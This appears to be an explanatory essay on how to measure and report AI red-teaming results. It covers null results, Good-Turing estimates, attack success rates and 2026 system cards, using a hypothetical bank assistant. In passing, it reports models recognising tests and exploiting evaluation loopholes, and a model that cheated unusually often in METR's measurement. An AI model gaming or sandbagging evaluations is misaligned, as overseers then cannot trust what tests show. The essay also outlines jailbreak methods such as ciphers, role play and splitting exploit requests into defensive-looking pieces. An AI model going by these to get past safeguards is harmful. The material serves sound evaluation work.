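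New participants may also be getting harder to find. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking chatbots. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The platform's online community has about 15,000 members, but he said the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. The company has added beginner challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, although he has an interest in attracting new contestants.

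### The case that a few patterns account for most failures

Some researchers would question whether a large crowd of testers is worth the effort. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues argue in *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) that an AI system with a fixed job, such as reviewing one type of contract, mostly fails in a small number of recurring ways. They cite an analysis of code written by 14 language models, in which two types of error made up 86% of the failures. A company could find the main patterns fairly quickly and fix each one.

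They also propose that the number of known patterns grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. On their cautious estimate, collecting ten times as many failures would reveal at most about four new patterns, and finding ten new patterns would take about 220 times as many failures. If that is right, the bank would soon have to pay a lot of money to find each new pattern.

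Arbuzov and colleagues call this growth rule an assumption and note that nobody has tested it by tracking discoveries within one fixed system. The number of patterns also depends on how finely researchers divide them. AssertionError, one of the two coding errors, means only that the program failed a check. That can happen for hundreds of unrelated reasons, and each may need its own repair. The evidence also comes from ordinary mistakes, such as errors in reviewing contracts, and not from attackers, who will look for another pattern when they see that a company has blocked one.

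Some evidence suggests that attacks also cluster around certain techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, the British and American AI institutes, and published research. Of these, 19 use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. But the researchers picked the 28 to represent a broad range of techniques, so the share doesn't show how common ciphers are among all successful attacks. Every jailbreak also had to work as a fixed template, which suits ciphers better than a conversation that changes with each reply.

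In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), role play was the most common component of combined attacks, with 331 uses. Frequent techniques were not necessarily the most effective. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of them. Automatic attacks appeared in only 51 and succeeded in 23.5%, although with so few conversations the true rate could be well above or below that. A technique can appear often in the records partly because testers already know it and like using it.

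Under the discovery model, a few failures can produce most of the reports while many others are rare. In the bank example, ten of the 250 failures (4%) produce 80% of the reports. Fixing those ten would cut reports by 80% but leave 240 failures. A fix that removes a cause shared by many failures could eliminate more of them. For example, the exchange classifier works against many different code words because it reads the request that defines them.

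How much the remaining failures matter depends on who encounters them. Customers run into failures by accident, so they would mostly notice that the common ones were gone. A thief looks for failures on purpose and can copy a rare attack that somebody else spent months finding, then use it on every one of the bank's customers.

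## What can be inferred when testers find little or nothing

Suppose the bank repairs every failure its testers reported and hires a second team, which finds nothing in two weeks. The first team's findings were easy to interpret. If the assistant paid a false invoice, and paid it again when the testers repeated the attack, it had that weakness. The second team's null result supports only the claim that, under the conditions it tested, failures of the kinds it looked for are probably rarer than some limit.

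### The rule of three

By the formula for repeated attempts, *n* independent attempts that each have a chance *p* of causing a failure will cause none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

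upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this *rule of three* to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that limits calculated this way are at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

If the second team made 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 uses. If customers use the assistant a million times a day, that result is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the team would need three million attempts without a failure.

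An old formula by Laplace gives a best guess of the failure rate rather than a limit on it. It treats every failure rate as equally plausible before testing, and puts the chance of failure on the next attempt at 1 / (*n* + 2) after *n* clean attempts. For 3,000 clean attempts, that is about 0.03%, or about 333 failures a day at a million attempts a day.

The same calculation gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate gets through a test with no failures. The table uses figures from Kaur. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in the comparison has 2,100.

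| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 attempts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

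For common failures, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a repair has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. In 520 attempts, it would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A run with no failures is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, and a run with exactly one is about seven times as likely, so either result is evidence that the repair worked. For rarer failures, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of the same length favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

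The number of attempts the bank needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator would need 915 clean attempts to accept that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but 92,097 to accept that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%.

### Three thousand fruitless hours

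The rule also applies to testing time. If discoveries happen at random at a steady rate, 3,000 hours without one give an upper limit on that rate of about 3 / 3,000, or one per 1,000 hours.

In Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours and then one in about 3,700. Much changed between the tests, so the hours can't simply be added together. But if the system and conditions had been the same, the second result would not have contradicted the first. The limit of one discovery per 1,000 hours would allow an average of 3.7 in 3,700 hours, so a single one is well within it. And if one discovery were equally likely to fall in any of the 6,700 hours, it would fall in the later test 55% of the time.

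Hours may also be the wrong unit, because people differ so much in skill. The first test had 183 active participants. If each counts as one attempt, the upper limit on the share of such people who would find a universal jailbreak is about 1.6%. Among the 339 people in the second test, that would mean up to five or six successes.

When some searches succeed and others don't, it is a mistake to average only the successful ones. Suppose five testers attack the same safeguard separately. One breaks it after 10 hours and another after 30, one gives up after 20, and two are still trying when their 80 hours run out. The average for the two successes is 20 hours, which makes the safeguard look weak. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illegal tasks, instead uses a method from medical statistics that treats a fruitless search as cut off, not as proof of safety. It counts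 the strategies tried, but the method works for hours too. At each success, the method multiplies the share of searches that have not yet succeeded by

1 − (successes at that time / searches still running)

At 10 hours, one of five running searches succeeds, so the estimated chance that a similar tester would still have found nothing is 4/5. At 30 hours, one of the three still running succeeds, which lowers the estimate to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. It remains 53% at 80 hours.

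### Good–Turing estimation

When a team finds a few failures, the rarest of them carry information about the ones it missed. Alan Turing developed a way of using this information while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good later published it. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

kinds of failure seen exactly once / all failures observed

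Suppose the bank's first team recorded 40 failures.

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Explains money laundering in a role play | 18 |
| Pays a false invoice | 11 |
| Gives wrong advice about overdraft fees | 6 |
| Reveals its hidden instructions | 2 |
| Forwards a bank statement to a stranger | 1 |
| Pays the rent twice | 1 |
| Insults a customer in Vietnamese | 1 |
| Total | 40 |

Three kinds of failure appeared only once among the 40, so the estimate is 3/40, or 7.5%. This is reasonable because, for each of those three failures, none of the other 39 is of the same kind, so it would have been new if testers had found it last.

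The 7.5% is a share of future failures, so it doesn't show how many kinds of failure are missing. There could be one that turns up fairly often or hundreds that each almost never do. The figure also covers only failures that the same team could find by working in the same way.

With so few failures, the estimate is rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61 / *n*, where *n* is the number of observations. For 40 failures, that is a typical error of 12 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimate was 20%, close to the 21% that the researchers took as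 the true value. If one more or one fewer meaning had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 27% or 13%.

If a team finds no failures, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, avoids this in software testing by counting every kind of behavior, harmful or not. He compares testers to ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they haven't caught. In his main example, a program called AFL spent a week feeding automatically generated files to an image-processing library and watching for crashes. Each route through the library's code counted as a species. The estimate is the number of routes taken exactly once, divided by the number of files.

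| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Files tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Routes taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next file takes a new route | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected time to the next new route | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new route | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row shows why testers shouldn't judge a search by how long ago they last found something. By that measure, the search seemed more productive after 24 hours than after 12, although new routes had become much rarer.

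AFL found no crashes. A crash would have been a new kind of behavior, so Böhme treats the Good–Turing estimate of 0.8 in a million as an upper bound on the chance that the next file causes one. If the files were independent, the rule of three would give a much lower bound, about 0.02 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful as a sign of whether the search is still reaching new behavior.

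Estimates of the total number of routes are less reliable. After 24 hours, Böhme's method estimated that AFL had covered about 98% of routes, which implies a total of roughly 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

An estimate based on testing cannot rule out a failure that almost never happens. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that it is easy to write a small program with a branch that has an infinitesimal chance of running. Similarly, testers could send a language model millions of ordinary messages without triggering a backdoor.

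### Assumptions that red teaming breaks

Red-team attempts are rarely independent. Test prompts often come from a few templates, and a model tends to respond similarly to variations of one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

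The problem is worse for human testers because they learn. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, for instance with another tester who knows nothing about the first attempt. If the bank's two weeks count as a single campaign, *n* is 1. The approximation 3 / *n* is inaccurate when *n* is this small, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, so the bank would know almost nothing about whether another team would succeed.

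The estimates also assume that the chance of each failure stays the same. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps files that reach new routes and uses them to make new ones. About six hours into the week, the number of routes seemed to be levelling off near 3,000, but then it jumped and the estimated coverage fell sharply. Böhme found that this bias shrank as the search went on. A red team can't rely on the bias shrinking, because new jailbreaks and model updates can change the chances at any time.

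A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those tested. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary chat. Even a low failure rate per use offers little protection against an attacker, who can repeat a rare attack once he has found it.

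An imperfect judge weakens the limit further. If the judge catches a random 80% of real failures, 3,000 attempts with none flagged are equivalent to about 2,400 with a perfect judge, and the limit rises to 0.125%. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, a run with nothing flagged sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the target may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 may have done so when its reasoning mentioned a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concludes that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Suppose the bank's assistant recognizes 90% of the 3,000 attempts as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves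 when it doesn't recognize a test, so the limit for real use is 1% instead of 0.1%. More tests that the assistant recognizes would not lower that limit.

### When success rates can be compared

People who compare two null results, or two attack success rates, are usually claiming that one system is safer than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for such claims. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial, where a new treatment isn't shown to be better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

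The researchers propose defining the quantity with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts: a precise criterion of success, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The success rate then estimates the probability that an attack under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution. Without the distribution, a 10% success rate describes only the requests the testers happened to choose.

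One of the paper's examples is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on the model Llama 2 13B, in which one method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. The first method varies the settings that control how randomly the model writes. Its success rate was 89%, with a request counted as a success if the best of the 392 answers was harmful. The second method adds a computer-generated string to the request, and its success rate was 31%. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be.

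The researchers also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the model set to give very random answers, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

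Rates counted the same way can still be poor measurements. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The judge's errors can also make one system look safer than another when it isn't. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, two systems each fail on half of attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

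*Comparison requires valid measurement* accepts that many red-team exercises are for discovering failures rather than measuring them. They can prove that a failure exists, or reveal one that nobody had thought of, without estimating a rate. Discovery and measurement also conflict. For example, a fraud specialist who notices that the assistant accepts altered account numbers should pursue that, even if it means abandoning the planned distribution of attacks. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Automated red teaming finds severe failures by concentrating on prompts that work, but it loses the information about how probable those failures are.

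The discovery view is convincing when an exercise finds something but less helpful when it doesn't, because a search that discovers nothing and measures nothing gives the bank only a record of effort. To learn more from a null result, Kaur suggests running the same kind of campaign against a system with a known weakness and estimating how often it would succeed against an acceptable system. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against weak systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely when the system is acceptable. A fixed set of prompts with a 0.1% failure rate would need about 4,400 clean attempts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign succeeds 85% of the time even against acceptable systems, that ratio falls to only 1.5 to 1. These rates are hypothetical, and the success rate against acceptable systems is hard to measure because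 it requires a system already known to be acceptable.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed if repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most predictable answer to each. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

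Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the altered model

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model was 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. The estimate for the original model is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. In tests of the method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about that size. The method needs white-box access. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of the prompt, and even harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

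A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then look at how the risk of the worst query grows with the number of queries. In their data, if *q* is the probability for the worst query, −ln *q* shrinks roughly as a power of that number. In a made-up example, it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase:

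| Number of queries | −ln *q* | Chance that the worst query produces the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, which is far fewer than the billions that popular models receive.

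Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. Their method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, varies them, and repeats. If it keeps the top 10% three times, and 30% of the final group count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method needs only ordinary access to the target and sometimes as few as 200 queries. However, they tested it on excessively long or repetitive answers, which a program can score easily, and built the prompts from another model's vocabulary. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often failures occur in real use.

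These forecasts are better suited to predicting how the assistant will fail with ordinary customers than with thieves, because Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble the test queries and that attackers won't adapt to the model. The bank could take a sample of real customer messages from a small trial and forecast how often the assistant will give bad overdraft advice to a million people. But the sample wouldn't represent the messages of a thief who changes the invoice after every refusal.

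## How to state the limits in an evaluation report

The bank's second team found nothing, and the bank now has to explain that result to its board and its regulator. They never met the testers and won't read the transcripts. If they learn only that the assistant passed, they can't tell whether the testers spent two weeks on skilled attacks or one afternoon on role play.

### A table with one row per factor

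A report can state the limits of an exercise in a table with four columns: the factor, what the team did, what it left out, and which conclusion the omission weakens. Each factor needs specific entries.

- *Threat model:* the attackers and victims the team considered, the criterion of success, and the full instructions to testers, since their wording may change what testers find.
- *Access:* the exact version and settings, the connected tools, every safeguard and whether it was on, and anything the testers could see that a user could not.
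- *Tools:* the attack software, the kinds of input it can send, and the judge's error rates, including which answers the team used to measure them.
- *Expertise:* how many testers took part and what they knew about attacks, the subject and the setting.
- *Languages:* the hours and attempts in each language, and who could read the answers.
- *Time:* the dates, the hours and attempts for each harm category, and the stopping rule.

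One more row lists the failures that the developer fixed and how the team retested them. Another records who chose and paid the testers, and who could edit or block their report.

The stopping rule matters because a developer can stop testing as soon as it gets a result it likes. Suppose a bank's assistant has serious flaws, but any single team has a 30% chance of missing them all. If the bank hires up to five teams and stops at the first one that finds nothing, it has an 83% chance of getting a clean report. The report should therefore list every exercise on the assistant, including those that found flaws.

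The next table fills in the rows for the bank's second team, with invented details.

| Factor | What the team did | What it left out | Conclusion this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Played thieves, dishonest customers and ordinary customers. A payment attack succeeded if money left the account. Full instructions in an appendix. | People who share a customer's phone | An abusive partner can't use the assistant to track a customer |
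| Access | Attacked version 1.4 with mailbox and payments. Customers had to confirm payments above $500. Account bans were off. | An email filter that the bank added on November 20 | The launch version behaves like version 1.4 |
| Tools | Sent chat messages and plain emails. In English, the AI judge caught 80 of 100 known failures and flagged 10 of 100 harmless answers. Testers read all 300 answers that it flagged and found no failures. | Email attachments, and the 2,700 answers that the judge passed | The assistant rejects false invoices in attachments, and no harmful answer escaped notice |
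| Expertise | Two jailbreakers, a fraud specialist, a former branch employee and a software security tester | Anyone who advises people in debt | The assistant's advice about loans is sound |
| Languages | English: 240 hours, 1,800 attempts. Spanish: 80 hours, 600 attempts. Vietnamese: 80 hours, 600 attempts. One native speaker each for Spanish and Vietnamese. | Messages that mix languages | The filters work for customers who switch between languages |
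| Time | November 2–13, 2026. Payment fraud: 150 hours, 1,125 attempts. Data leaks: 100 hours, 750 attempts. Bad advice: 80 hours, 600 attempts. Nine other categories together: 70 hours, 525 attempts. Stopped after 400 hours, as planned. | Frauds that take longer than two weeks, and a thorough search of the nine smaller categories | A patient thief would fail, and failures in those nine categories are rare |
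| Repairs | Repeated the 40 attacks that had worked on version 1.3, five times each, and tried 20 new variations of the two most common kinds. None worked. | New variations of the other five kinds | The bank removed the causes of those five kinds of failure |
| Independence | The bank chose and paid the team. It could correct facts but not remove findings. One earlier team had tested version 1.3. | A review by someone the bank did not choose | An outsider would judge the answers the same way |

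Without the table, the bank could truthfully write that the team made 3,000 attempts across twelve harm categories. The time row shows that nine of those categories each got fewer than eight hours and about 58 attempts. The bank also shouldn't use the 3,000 attempts to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, because the testers adapted each attempt to the last reply.

Because account bans were off, the team's failure to break the assistant is slightly stronger evidence than it looks. The report should also include details like this that strengthen the result, or readers will underrate it.

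### Three weak sentences

The bank's first draft contains the sentence "Extensive red teaming found no serious issues." A reader can't tell how much work "extensive" means. "Serious" also lets the bank decide after the test which failures count. The evidence in the table supports a more exact claim:

> Five testers attacked version 1.4 of the assistant for 400 hours in November 2026. They found no way to make it pay a false invoice or send a customer's data to a stranger. They did not test invoices in attachments or the email filter added after the exercise.

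To support the result, the bank can add that the first team found 40 failures in version 1.3 in the same number of hours, so a search of this size can find failures in this product when they are common enough. If the bank wrote only that red teaming can't prove the assistant safe, which is true of every exercise, it would weaken the claim further by leaving out the evidence from 1,125 attempts at payment fraud.

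A claim that Anthropic made in June 2026 is better than the bank's draft but has some of the same gaps. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. This identifies some of the testers, the kind of failure and the rough amount of work. As Quartz reports it, the claim does not specify how many hours each organisation spent or how many forbidden requests a jailbreak had to unlock to count as universal.

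SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Two sides in such a dispute can both be right if one means any jailbreak and the other means a universal one. If a developer publishes its criterion for a jailbreak before launch, outsiders have a way to settle the question.

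The bank's second weak sentence is "We tested the assistant in English, Spanish and Vietnamese." It is true, but it suggests equal effort and equally good judging. For Vietnamese, the evidence supports this:

> One native speaker spent 80 hours attacking the assistant in Vietnamese and made 600 attempts. She confirmed no failures. She read only the answers that an AI judge had flagged, and nobody has measured how many harmful answers the judge misses in Vietnamese.

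With little extra work, the tester could read a random sample of the Vietnamese answers that the judge passed. The bank could then replace the caveat in the last sentence with an estimate of the share that should have failed.

The third weak sentence is "We have fixed all reported vulnerabilities." It could mean that the bank blocked 40 particular messages or that it removed the weaknesses behind them. The retest supports a claim between the two:

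> All 40 attacks that worked on version 1.3 failed against version 1.4, in five attempts each. So did 20 new variations of the false invoice and the money-laundering role play. The testers did not try new variations of the other five kinds of failure.

Claims about repairs need the same care. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (July 2026) reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had prompted US export controls. The figure is more useful than the word "fixed" because it gives a rate for a specific technique.

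A reader still won't know whether a different technique would work or how often an attacker can retry. Retries matter because if 1% of independent attempts succeed, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success within 69 attempts. A developer should also say when nobody has confirmed a fix, as with the final GPT-5.5 safeguards, which AISI could not verify.

### Existing guidance

In their 2024 study of six public exercises, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-team results. Developers had published examples of harmful outputs in only three of the six, and in one of these the developer released all 38,961 attacks. For some of the others, the organisations considered the details too sensitive to share.

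Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, a team should set its threat model, its criteria for success and the level of risk it would accept. During the exercise, it should consider whether its resources match those of a real adversary and what blind spots its members may share. Afterward, it should report the time, computing and money it used, give its reasons for withholding any details, and name the person responsible for each fix.

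*AI security testing* is a more technical guide for security testers from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. It advises teams to set minimum coverage criteria before they test an AI agent. The criteria should specify which layers the team will test (the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents), how deeply, and with how many test inputs. OWASP also tells teams to report the threats they did not test, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings".

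Two further recommendations from OWASP would improve the bank's report. Testers should confirm that each safeguard works under normal conditions before attacking it, because otherwise they can't tell whether the attack defeated the safeguard or the safeguard never worked. They should also repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds, instead of a single pass or fail, because a model may respond differently each time.

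McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write a third guide, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for developers' public reports on benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. They wrote it for fixed tests, not red teaming, but say that much of it would apply to other kinds of evaluation.

| Topic | Feffer and colleagues | OWASP | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, existing safeguards and stage of development | The same version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production | Exact version and active safeguards |
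| Threat | Threat model, and why this weakness takes priority | Every place where outside input can enter the system | Threat model, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| People | Expertise, diversity, incentives and blind spots | Expertise in both AI and attacks on software | Who the human graders were and how often they agreed |
| Amount of testing | Time, computing and money | Depth of testing and number of inputs | Number of questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
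| Judging | Criteria for success | A way to detect success for each attack | Whether the team checked an AI grader against people or other AI graders |
| Repairs | How to measure whether a repair works | A retest after each repair | None |

The three guides complement one another. Feffer and colleagues pay the most attention to the testers, OWASP to untested parts of the system, and McCaslin and colleagues to measurement. None of their lists includes hours per language or per harm category, so a report could satisfy all three without disclosing how little time testers spent on Vietnamese.

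McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to report which results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered those results in advance. Registering them would stop the bank from redefining "serious" after the test. The bank could commit beforehand to delaying the launch if anyone gets the assistant to pay a false invoice, or if any attack leaks a customer's data in more than one of ten repetitions, and readers could then compare the outcome with that commitment.

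They also ask how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. If the bank's testers finish on a Friday and the assistant launches on Monday, their findings probably had little effect on the decision to launch.

McCaslin and colleagues caution that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A report can therefore meet the standard even if the test it describes is poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate it, partly to learn which of its recommendations are hard to follow.

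Developers also have legal and quasi-legal reasons to document their tests. McCaslin and colleagues call evaluations of dangerous capabilities a key component of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under Anthropic's internal compliance framework for the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, outside evaluators test different versions of a model, and Anthropic uses their results in its launch decisions.

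### Three system cards from 2026

A developer usually publishes a *system card*, a report on its safety tests, when it releases a model. This section compares the bank's table with three cards from the second half of 2026: OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The comparison is limited to the cards' coverage of jailbreak tests by private organisations.

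| | GPT-5.6 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four organisations, without names | Four organisations, without names | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |
| Effort | More than a month, starting June 3 | No dates, hours or attempts | Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests. 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts, no hours. Gray Swan: 24 coding scenarios and 200 queries. |
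| Special access | The monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | Feedback on which safeguards blocked an attack | No details |
| Result | OpenAI mitigated all findings before launch, but gives no number | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | No universal jailbreak by Trajectory Labs, and an explanation of 11 possible breaks |
| Languages | No details | No details | No details |

Anthropic's account is the most informative of the three. Trajectory Labs' task was to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic permits. In the other 10, the testers divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational.

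Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one, but a less capable model supplied the critical final steps. Anthropic doesn't count these four as successful jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided.

A reader can disagree with that judgment because Anthropic explains what happened. Fable 5.1 did not write a complete attack in any of the ten sessions, but in four of them an attacker could have used it on the way to a working exploit, so the number of successes depends on which criterion the reader applies. Anthropic's view that Fable 5.1 added little would be more convincing if testers had given the same tasks to the weaker model alone and reported the results.

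The number of hours also helps a reader estimate how much a result rules out. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 74 hours without one would still be compatible with an average of one every 25 hours. The result therefore can't show that Fable 5.1 would take longer to break than GPT-5.5, whose cyber safeguards AISI broke in six hours. Anthropic gives no hours for 10a Labs, so a reader can't make even this rough calculation for its testing.

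Anthropic also gives a clear stopping rule for one of its internal tests, in which an automated attacker can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times. The attacker is told when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model. It lists the changes since the previous version, such as removing two tasks and adding seven, and reran the older models so the results are comparable.

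OpenAI provides less information about its private testers. Its September card reports a null result without the start date and minimum duration that its July card gave. The September card is fairly clear about what counted as a jailbreak, which had to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. But it doesn't report hours or attempts, so a reader can't tell how hard the four organisations looked.

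In its own search on the same model, OpenAI did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. It added mitigations and says it is still testing them. Quoting only the private organisations' null result would therefore give too favorable a picture. To OpenAI's credit, both results appear in the same part of the card.

OpenAI gives a good example of stating a limit beside the number it affects. It reported over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explains that the second figure covers one portion of the testing and counts only the computing used by the target model, not the attacking models. It adds that its newer attackers use computing more efficiently. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than a third as hard.

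The September card also describes specific gaps in protection. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for harmful actions the user didn't request, but the monitoring doesn't cover one of the developer interfaces. On another, the monitor can't automatically pause some conversations. A company that builds on GPT-6 Astra can check whether either limit applies to its product.

It is harder to tell who could edit the findings. Anthropic says it contracted its outside testers, so readers know about the business relationship, but not whether the testers could publish a different account. OpenAI reports one evaluation well in its July card. It labels its account of METR's results as its own summary and links to METR's full report, so readers can compare the two. METR declined to treat its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities as robust, because the model cheated unusually often. OpenAI's summary includes this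 and adds OpenAI's own, more favorable explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and greater persistence.

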